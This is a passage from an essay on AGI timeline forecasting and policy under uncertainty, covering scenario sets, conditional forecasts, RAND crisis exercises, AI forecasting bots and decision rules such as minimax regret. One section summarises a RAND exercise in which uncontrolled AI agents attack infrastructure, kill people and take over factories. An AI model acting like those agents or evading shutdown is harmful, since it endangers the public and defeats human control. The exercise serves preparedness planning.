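Even in the fastest scenario, robots are still below human level when AI has reached human level in every mental ability. In the slow scenario, AI can control a simulated arm through an hour-long task, but the physical scores don't rise because robots struggle to apply what they learned in simulation to the physical world.

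The software column is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed the four hours of the "stalls" scenario in November, before the paper came out. The two days in the next row appear to mean 48 hours, since the same table gives ten hours as less than a day, and GPT-6 Astra was already at about a working week in September 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper describes.

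The British set has five scenarios built on six uncertainties, because the office now treats job losses separately from AI adoption. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows and robots do repetitive work in controlled places such as factories. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does, and robots do some tasks among people but are rare outside industry. In "Take-Off", AI surpasses experts at virtually all mental tasks and robots do complex work in many industries. Physical jobs still hold up comparatively well in 2030, and the office expects large-scale automation of them to come later and to be increasingly likely by 2040.

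| | *AI 2027* | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | One, with two endings | Four, with eight variants | Five |
| Main difference between them | One decision in late 2027 | Speed of progress | Six uncertainties |
| Treatment of robots | Follow from superhuman research | Scored separately from mental abilities | Improve along with AI in general |

The British scenarios are the most useful of the three for thinking about consequences. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both assume AI with a capability score of 3 out of 5. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In the second, firms replace workers, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Planners therefore couldn't determine which scenario to prepare for from AI's capabilities in 2030 alone.

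The weakness of the five British scenarios is that robotics never diverges from the rest of AI. None combines slow progress in desk work with a breakthrough in robotics, or superhuman software with robots stuck at today's level. The OECD's variants cover some of these cases. In "Simple Robots", progress slows overall but robots learn to cope with clutter and changing light, and in "Digital-Only AI", mental abilities advance but robots do not improve. England's health department has adapted three of the British scenarios for health and social care. Many jobs there involve lifting and washing people, so a version with a surprise in robotics would be well worth adding.

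### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Every detail a writer adds makes a story easier to imagine and, at the same time, less likely to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Each step looks like a safe bet. The chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. Even at 90% per step, it is only 35%.

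People tend to judge an outcome more likely when a plausible cause is added to it, and even professional forecasters make this mistake. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the first group's question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion. The invasion made the break easier to believe by giving a reason for it. A month-by-month account of AI taking over its own development could affect readers in the same way.

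But the 11% is the chance of one exact path, and other paths may lead to the same outcome. Someone could think *AI 2027* is almost certainly wrong in its details and still assign a high probability to AI automating AI research within a few years. The objection is a reason not to judge that probability by how convincing the scenario is.

Scenario writers also reply that their stories are meant to test plans and don't need to be probable. CFG, a Brussels think tank, says it chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* "not only for plausibility" but as varied starting points for policy. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

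This is a good defence of the British and OECD sets, which come without probabilities. It works less well for *AI 2027*, which presented its path as the most likely one, so others can fairly grade it as a forecast. An official with a limited budget also still needs probabilities to decide which futures deserve a plan, because there are endless improbable ones. If the writers give no odds, readers may supply their own, perhaps by treating five scenarios as equally likely or by taking the middle one as the forecast. The specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed did have expectations, which mostly matched the two middle scenarios.

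### Forecasts that depend on an early sign

A conditional forecast connects a scenario to evidence that people can watch for. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that robots will displace a large share of factory workers by 2035. The early sign is a robot that learns unfamiliar factory jobs within a week, and the forecaster gives that a 30% chance of appearing by 2029. If it appears, the chance of the disruption rises to 50%. The numbers are invented, but together they determine what the forecaster should think if the sign doesn't appear:

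P(disruption) = P(sign) × P(disruption, if sign) + P(no sign) × P(disruption, if no sign)

0.20 = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × x

x = 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 0.07

Out of 100 imagined futures, 30 have the sign, and 15 of those also have the disruption. Five of the other 70 have the disruption, so the chance of disruption without the sign is about 7%.

Forecasters can easily forget that a sign's absence is also evidence. A forecaster might be at 20%, give the sign a 30% chance of appearing, and plan to move to 50% if it appears but stay at 20% if it doesn't. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the current forecast should already be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29, or 29%. The sign also needs a deadline, or its absence will never count as evidence.

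Sarma and colleagues would like more forecasts that depend on what governments do, because an official can't tell from a single probability, such as 20%, whether a given policy would change it. Such conditional forecasts are harder to interpret. Forecasters might give a higher chance of mass unemployment if the government pays for retraining than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to pay when they expect job losses. The retraining could still reduce unemployment. To estimate a policy's effect, a planner has to compare what would happen with and without it under otherwise identical conditions, and no one can check the estimate for a policy the government rejects.

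### Finding the questions worth asking

Some signs are much more informative than others. One simple measure is how much the forecaster expects their Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, to improve once the answer is known. If a sign has probability p, and seeing it would change the forecast by d, the expected improvement is

p × d² / (1 − p)

For the robot that learns in a week, p = 0.3 and d = 0.3, which gives 0.039. An equally likely sign that would move the forecast only from 20% to 25% gives 0.001, about 36 times less. A more dramatic sign isn't necessarily better. One that would raise the forecast to 90% but has only a 1% chance of appearing gives 0.005.

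The Forecasting Research Institute uses the same idea in its conditional trees. An interviewer asks an expert to name an event in the next few years that would greatly change their view of some distant outcome. The expert estimates how likely the event is and says what they would believe about the outcome if it happened. Assuming it does happen, they then name a later event that would change their view again, and repeating this step produces a branching tree of questions. Other forecasters then estimate how much the answer to each question would change their own views.

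In a 2024 study, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions relevant to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then made the conditional forecasts. By their estimates, the questions from the trees due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

The group had only eight people, and the result measures how far they expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. Still, it suggests that many questions that get attention on forecasting sites would hardly affect anyone's view of the long run.

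### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

An event can greatly change a forecast without changing what anyone should do. RAND puts people in simulated crises to find out which uncertainties affect decisions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of its simulations for officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. Rich Girven, who co-wrote a report on one series, describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

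An exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. The players hear a briefing and recommend a response, then learn of a new development and advise the president again.

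Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of a crisis exercise, the first in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In the first round, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and have begun taking over factories.

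The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so the players wanted a much faster way to trace such attacks.

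Players wanted to shut down the dangerous robots and leave the rest running, but doubted that the government could do this. It would need to know which robots were in use and to reach the companies that run them, some of them abroad. Some players suggested that off switches would have to be physically built in, because an attacker who controlled the software could disable any other kind. Manufacturers would have to decide to do this years before a crisis.

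*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players first heard that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached it and had asked for government support. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Those more worried about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on what they took "AGI" to mean, so the confusion over definitions would also affect officials' decisions in a real emergency.

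Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped design. The advice depended partly on whether AI had strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. The participants' highest priority was better monitoring for outbreaks, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

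Participants made these recommendations in a two-hour game, whereas real officials would face weeks of political pressure, fatigue and conflicting intelligence. RAND's analysts also picked out the main issues from notes, and Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, so the results aren't like those of a controlled experiment. But the finding about blame doesn't need much statistical support, because the responses plainly conflict, and the exercise revealed this before a crisis occurred.

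### AI systems as forecasters

Trees and scenarios need many forecasts, and AI could supply them cheaply. A typical AI forecaster, or bot, searches the news for background on a question, reads what it finds and searches again. Its language model then makes several separate forecasts, and a program combines them. The developer may also correct for past errors. For example, if events the bot gave a 90% chance have happened only 80% of the time, the program lowers such forecasts.

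The most convincing tests use questions about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of its best human forecasters in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The humans did better every time, though in one quarter the difference could have been chance. In May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot. In the site's open tournament that spring, a bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but most entrants answered few of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd.

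Some researchers have reported that AI already matches superforecasters, but they mostly tested it on past events. The outcome may have been in the model's training data, or a search may turn up an article written after the event. Instructing the model to ignore this information doesn't reliably work.

ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by using questions that have not yet been resolved. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. In October 2025 the best AI had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and had overtaken the general public. Extending the trend, the institute expected AI to catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.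 In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that some of those superforecasters didn't think the milestone would mean much. The human scores date from a single round in 2024, so people and machines answered different questions and can be compared only through a statistical adjustment. Many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where fast access to data helps a lot. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, and one may pass by luck. If each of 20 systems had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress these points, but they are sound criticisms of the comparison.

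Even a clear win on ForecastBench would be little evidence that a bot can forecast the arrival of general AI. On short questions, a bot can look up how often similar events have happened, and its developer can correct its errors against hundreds of known results. Neither method works for general AI, because there are no past arrivals to learn from. A language model has also read the surveys, the Metaculus dates and *AI 2027*, so its forecast may largely repeat theirs.

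AI forecasters may be more useful for the smaller questions along the way. A bot could estimate every branch of a conditional tree in an afternoon, check that the probabilities are consistent, and repeat this each week as news arrives. Many of the questions, such as whether by 2029 a robot will learn a new factory job within a week, will have answers soon enough for people to check the bot's accuracy.

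## Choosing actions that hold up across different futures

A government with five scenarios and several conflicting forecasts still has to decide what to spend money on this year. It can pick one forecast and choose the best policy for that future, or look for a policy that works tolerably well in every future it takes seriously. Decision theorists have proposed rules for both approaches, and people who follow different rules can reach different decisions even when they agree on the facts.

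### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government thinks general AI with capable robots may arrive by 2030, by 2040 or only after 2060. It can wait. It can prepare in ways it can later reverse, such as drafting laws for larger unemployment payments without bringing them into force. Or it can restructure early, rebuilding its schools, taxes and pensions on the assumption that machines will soon do most jobs. The costs in this table are invented.

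| Policy | By 2030 | By 2040 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Prepare reversibly | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Restructure early | 20 | 25 | 50 |

The most familiar rule is expected value. A planner multiplies each cost by the probability of that future, adds up the results and chooses the policy with the lowest total. With probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%, the expected cost of waiting is

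0.05 × 100 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.70 × 0 = 12.5

Preparing comes to 12.75 and restructuring to 42.25, so waiting is narrowly the best choice. With probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, waiting comes to 19 and preparing to 14.5, so preparing is better. Two planners whose probabilities for 2030 and 2040 each differ by only five percentage points can therefore choose different policies, and nobody has a track record that could show which of them is right.

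Under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on the probabilities, a planner can choose a policy without using them. Under the maximin rule, proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, the planner picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst costs here are 100 for waiting, 40 for preparing and 50 for restructuring, so the planner prepares.

Another is minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the future that arrives:

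regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost of any policy in that future

If general AI arrives by 2030, waiting costs 100 and restructuring would have cost 20, so the regret of waiting is the difference, 80. The planner calculates the regret of each policy in each future this way, then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | By 2030 | By 2040 | After 2060 | Largest regret |
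|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 15 | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare reversibly | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Restructure early | 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

This planner prepares too, but the two rules don't always agree. If restructuring cost 39 after 2060 instead of 50, its worst outcome would be one unit better than preparing's. A maximin planner would then restructure, no matter how unlikely arrival by 2030 seemed. The regret planner would still prepare, because restructuring's largest regret would be 39.

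Climate economists have used both rules. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin decisions as often too conservative. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared policies across 100 versions of a climate-economy model. It found that avoiding regret led to faster emissions cuts than averaging the models did, because cutting too little could cause much more regret than cutting too much. The invented table is lopsided in the same direction, since waiting can cost 80 more than necessary and restructuring at most 50 more.

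A drawback of minimax regret is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose a proposed crash programme would bring a gain of 15 if general AI arrived by 2030, but a loss of 200 if it came by 2040 and 300 if it came after 2060. The programme's largest regret is 300, so the planner rejects it. But it raises the best possible result for 2030, which increases the largest regret of preparing from 20 to 55. The largest regret of restructuring stays at 50, so restructuring becomes the recommended policy, even though the outcomes of preparing and restructuring haven't changed.

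### When a better forecast is worth having

The expected-value calculation also shows how accurate a forecast needs to be. Suppose the chance of arrival by 2040 stays at 25% while the chance of arrival by 2030 varies, with the rest going to "after 2060". Waiting then has the lowest expected cost if the chance for 2030 is below about 5.4%, preparing has the lowest from there up to about 54%, and restructuring has the lowest above that.

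A planner whose estimate rises from 15% to 45% should still take the same action. A better forecast is useful only if it might move the estimate past one of the two points where the best action changes. If the current estimate is 20%, and a study would move it to either 15% or 25%, the study is worth nothing for this decision. If the estimate is 5%, and a study is equally likely to move it to 0% or 10%, the planner would wait in the first case and prepare in the second. The average cost falls from 12.5 to about 10.9, so the study is worth up to 1.6 units.

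With probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, a planner who could learn the true date would always choose the policy with the lowest cost for that date, which would reduce the average cost from 14.5 to 6.5. Even a perfect forecast is therefore worth at most 8 units. It would make no sense to pay more than that for any forecast, or to suffer more than that in damage by delaying the decision to wait for one.

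### Robust decision-making

Real governments face far more than three futures and three policies. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making, a procedure that uses computers to search through many combinations of both. It runs as follows:

1. Officials and the people their decision affects agree on the goals, the candidate policies, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
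2. Analysts simulate every policy in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. Software searches the results for the conditions that best separate a policy's failures from its successes.
4. The group revises the policy to deal with those conditions, or decides that the protection would cost too much, and tests again.

According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the cycle continues until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy, one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. Analysts often set a limit on regret and count the futures in which each policy stays within it. With a limit of 25 in the invented table, preparing stays within the limit in all three futures, while waiting and restructuring each do so in two.

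An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. They used a model with 30 uncertain inputs to generate 1,611 futures, all consistent with economic history since 1950. Emissions by the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures. The tax alone did slightly better if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise the combination did better. They then used a computer to search the inputs they had not yet varied for a future that would overturn this conclusion, and found none.

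Officials who disagree about how serious climate change will be could still agree on the combination. The procedure considers probabilities only at the end, when people can ask how likely the failures would have to be for them to prefer another plan. The 5.4% switching point is a threshold of this kind.

### An application to automation policy

Such studies are still rare for AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post, says its writer had not yet come across any computer modelling of this kind in work on AI governance. Economic policy has at least one example. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how far tasks depend on one another. The last of these resembles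 the "weak links" assumption that divides economists.

Sytsma distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do now, such as making hotel beds, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out, such as welding in a car factory. All the best-performing policy packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Sytsma suggests moderately restraining horizontal automation if the aim is to keep growth at its historical pace while limiting inequality.

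The result about vertical automation holds for different numbers in one economic model, but that doesn't show that it would hold in other models. It is also partly expected, because vertical automation by definition raises output without directly displacing anyone. A government would find it hard to act on the result, since a language model that helps an accountant check invoices may do both kinds of automation in the same afternoon. Sytsma recommends that researchers first develop better ways to tell the two kinds apart in company and industry data.

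### Triggers and the value of keeping options open

An adaptive plan lets a government change its policy over time. It consists of a first step, a list of things to watch, and further steps that the government will take if certain triggers, which are observable events chosen in advance, occur. Schlumberger et al. (2026) describe a version used in environmental planning that combines initial actions with long-term options and signals for adaptation, so that planners don't lock themselves into a single course.

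Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that it will need a national retraining system in the 2030s. Building the whole system now would cost 50. Doing nothing would cost 100 if the need arose, or 30 on average. A third plan is to spend 10 now on the law, the courses and a pilot, and another 45 on the rest only if a trigger occurs. On average this costs

10 + 0.3 × 45 = 23.5

The adaptive plan costs 5 more than building the system immediately if the government ends up needing it, and 40 less if it doesn't. The saving comes from deciding later with better information, and it grows with uncertainty about whether the system will be needed.

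In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to national security. They advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy is neither to win a race to advanced AI nor to slow it down, so a government could follow it without first settling when AGI will arrive.

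### What RAND's report on AGI forecasts recommends

Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND devotes a chapter to acting on uncertain forecasts. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers directed the drafting, then checked and revised the text. Readers can judge its arguments on their merits, but its facts need checking against their sources, and some are already out of date. For example, Sarma and colleagues write that leading models perform well below experts on FrontierMath, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

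A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If general AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may respond with chaotic rules. A government that prepared in the 2020s for general AI that doesn't arrive until 2050 would only have paid early for technical staff, testing facilities and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

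They also give reasons not to rely too heavily on the argument from unequal costs. Rules that come too early can favour large companies over new ones, concentrate power by holding back open-source developers, and block defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, but RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares simulated economies with and without general AI agents from 2025 to 2045, which can help estimate what a country would give up by avoiding agents. Taken far enough, the argument could also justify almost any spending on precautions.

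In the invented table, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, preparing has a lower expected cost than waiting only if its cost after 2060 is below 17.5. The table puts that cost at 10, so for anyone who thinks this leaves out more than 7.5 units of lost innovation, waiting has the lower expected cost. The argument therefore supports low-cost, reversible preparation much better than it supports heavy restrictions.

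Sarma and colleagues recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should respond to what a system can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Support for research, computing infrastructure and training should continue steadily, since stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can expand when job losses or falling wages appear, but governments first need years to pass laws and set up retraining. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, likewise argues that there is reason to start now without knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, change them gradually or create new ones.

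They also suggest five indicators:

| Indicator | What to watch | Dispute it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Tests that memorised answers can't pass | Whether current methods are enough |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic use | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How fast abilities change the economy |
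| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether abilities still improve with scale | Whether scaling has diminishing returns |
| Sensitive abilities | Security tests in areas such as hacking and biology | When knowledge becomes practical ability |

None of the five indicators measures ordinary physical work. A government that followed only these might learn a lot about AI in offices and laboratories and still be surprised by robots in care homes. It could also track how long a robot takes to learn an unfamiliar job and how often a person has to step in.

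Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions about long timelines when, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks without help or substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close, since GPT-6 Astra already completes about half of the week-long tasks in METR's tests, although those are tidier than most real projects.

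They don't want these events to trigger a fixed response, though. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what each milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The warning is fair, but a trigger that leads only to reassessment is easy to ignore. A government could commit to the procedure instead of the outcome, for example by promising a public review within a month and a recorded decision within three months.

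### Choosing the futures

Planners have to choose which futures to include, even if they use maximin, regret or robust decision-making to avoid assigning probabilities. Leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the government drops "after 2060" from the table as too pessimistic about AI, the largest regret of restructuring falls from 50 to 10, and restructuring replaces preparing as the minimax regret choice. Adding a sufficiently disastrous arrival in 2028 could also switch the choice to restructuring. The gap between 2040 and 2060 matters less, because a column for 2050 with costs between those of its neighbours would not change the choice.

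In the forum discussion *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, one participant concedes that the charge of arbitrariness is justified, but replies that researchers have methods for selecting scenarios and can combine these with judgement. Planners can also test a policy against several sets of probabilities and report which ones would make it a bad choice. Expected-value calculations have the same problem, because their users must also choose the futures, and must then give each one an exact probability. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish the list of futures with the recommendation, rather than to go back to a single forecast.

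### Triggers that come too late

The retraining plan assumed that the trigger would always occur in time. If it did so in only half of the cases where the government needed the system, the plan would cost

10 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 100) = 31.75

on average, slightly more than doing nothing. The trigger has to come in time in at least 61% of those cases for the plan to be worthwhile.

Some obvious triggers could fail this test. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a scenario in which people move into short-term contracts and part-time jobs with unsteady incomes, but the headline unemployment rate never rises enough to prompt a response. In the paper's "Fast" scenario, AI and robotics improve together, and jobs disappear much faster than tax and welfare systems can adapt.

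Planners can partly address this by choosing a trigger for action that leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for AI agents that can complete 2,000-hour tasks half the time. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, so the government has to start when the horizon is about 31 hours. GPT-6 Astra has probably passed that point already. If the horizon doubles every 20 months, the rate METR found for Tesla's driving software, it grows only 2.3-fold in two years, so the government could start much closer to the final ability. A government may therefore need earlier triggers for office work than for physical work. Earlier triggers also cause more false alarms, so the steps they set off should be inexpensive.

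### Robust but mediocre

Preparing is the best policy in only one of the three futures. If the government had good reason to put 90% on "after 2060", 9% on 2040 and 1% on 2030, preparing would cost 10.75 on average and waiting only 3.7. The government would spend about 7 units more to protect against outcomes it had good reason to consider unlikely. A cautious policy can also miss a large gain. Sytsma found that many policies achieve moderate growth, but growth large enough to transform the economy requires increasingly specific policies and technological conditions.

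Robust decision-making is meant to make this trade-off clear, so that people who still choose to gamble know what they would have to believe to justify it. Organisations also differ in the risks they can take. A research funder can back ten unlikely projects and lose nine of them, but a country can't spread its risk across ten pension systems. For decisions like pensions, it seems reasonable to give up some of the gain in the best future to avoid ruin in the worst when nobody can defend a forecast of 90%.

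### Effects that no table contains

The hardest objection to answer is that every method described so far covers only effects that someone has thought of. In her 2016 paper "Cluelessness", the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers how people can judge their actions when the unforeseen consequences may be far larger than the foreseen ones. She distinguishes two cases. In the first, helping someone across a road might slightly change the traffic, and so change who meets whom and which children are born. This might lead to the birth of a future tyrant or prevent one, and there is no reason to expect either result more than the other. Greaves thinks people can reasonably set such effects aside.

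In the other case, which she calls complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a government institute that tests AI may catch dangerous systems before their release, but its approval may also reassure the public so much that companies release more systems, faster. Either effect could be larger. Simulating thousands of futures doesn't help if the model leaves out public trust, and if the model includes it, the modeller had to guess how strongly it affects releases.

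Several writers reply that people can protect themselves without foreseeing what will happen. Lempert, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, assumes that experts and officials will be surprised, and recommends using several different models and continuing to learn. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) collects methods from many fields that work when nobody can forecast the outcome, including ways to make a system sturdier or quicker to react. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) proposes "precautionary monitoring", in which a government introducing a policy tracks a wide range of variables, not just those it expects to change. If care robots arrived in nursing homes, the government might record how often relatives visit as well as how many residents fall.

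These measures help only with surprises that people notice while they can still correct them, so Collingridge's dilemma still applies. They also have unforeseen effects, so they don't escape complex cluelessness entirely. For example, detailed data on every workplace could help an agency spot a problem with robots early, but a later government could use the same data to control workers.
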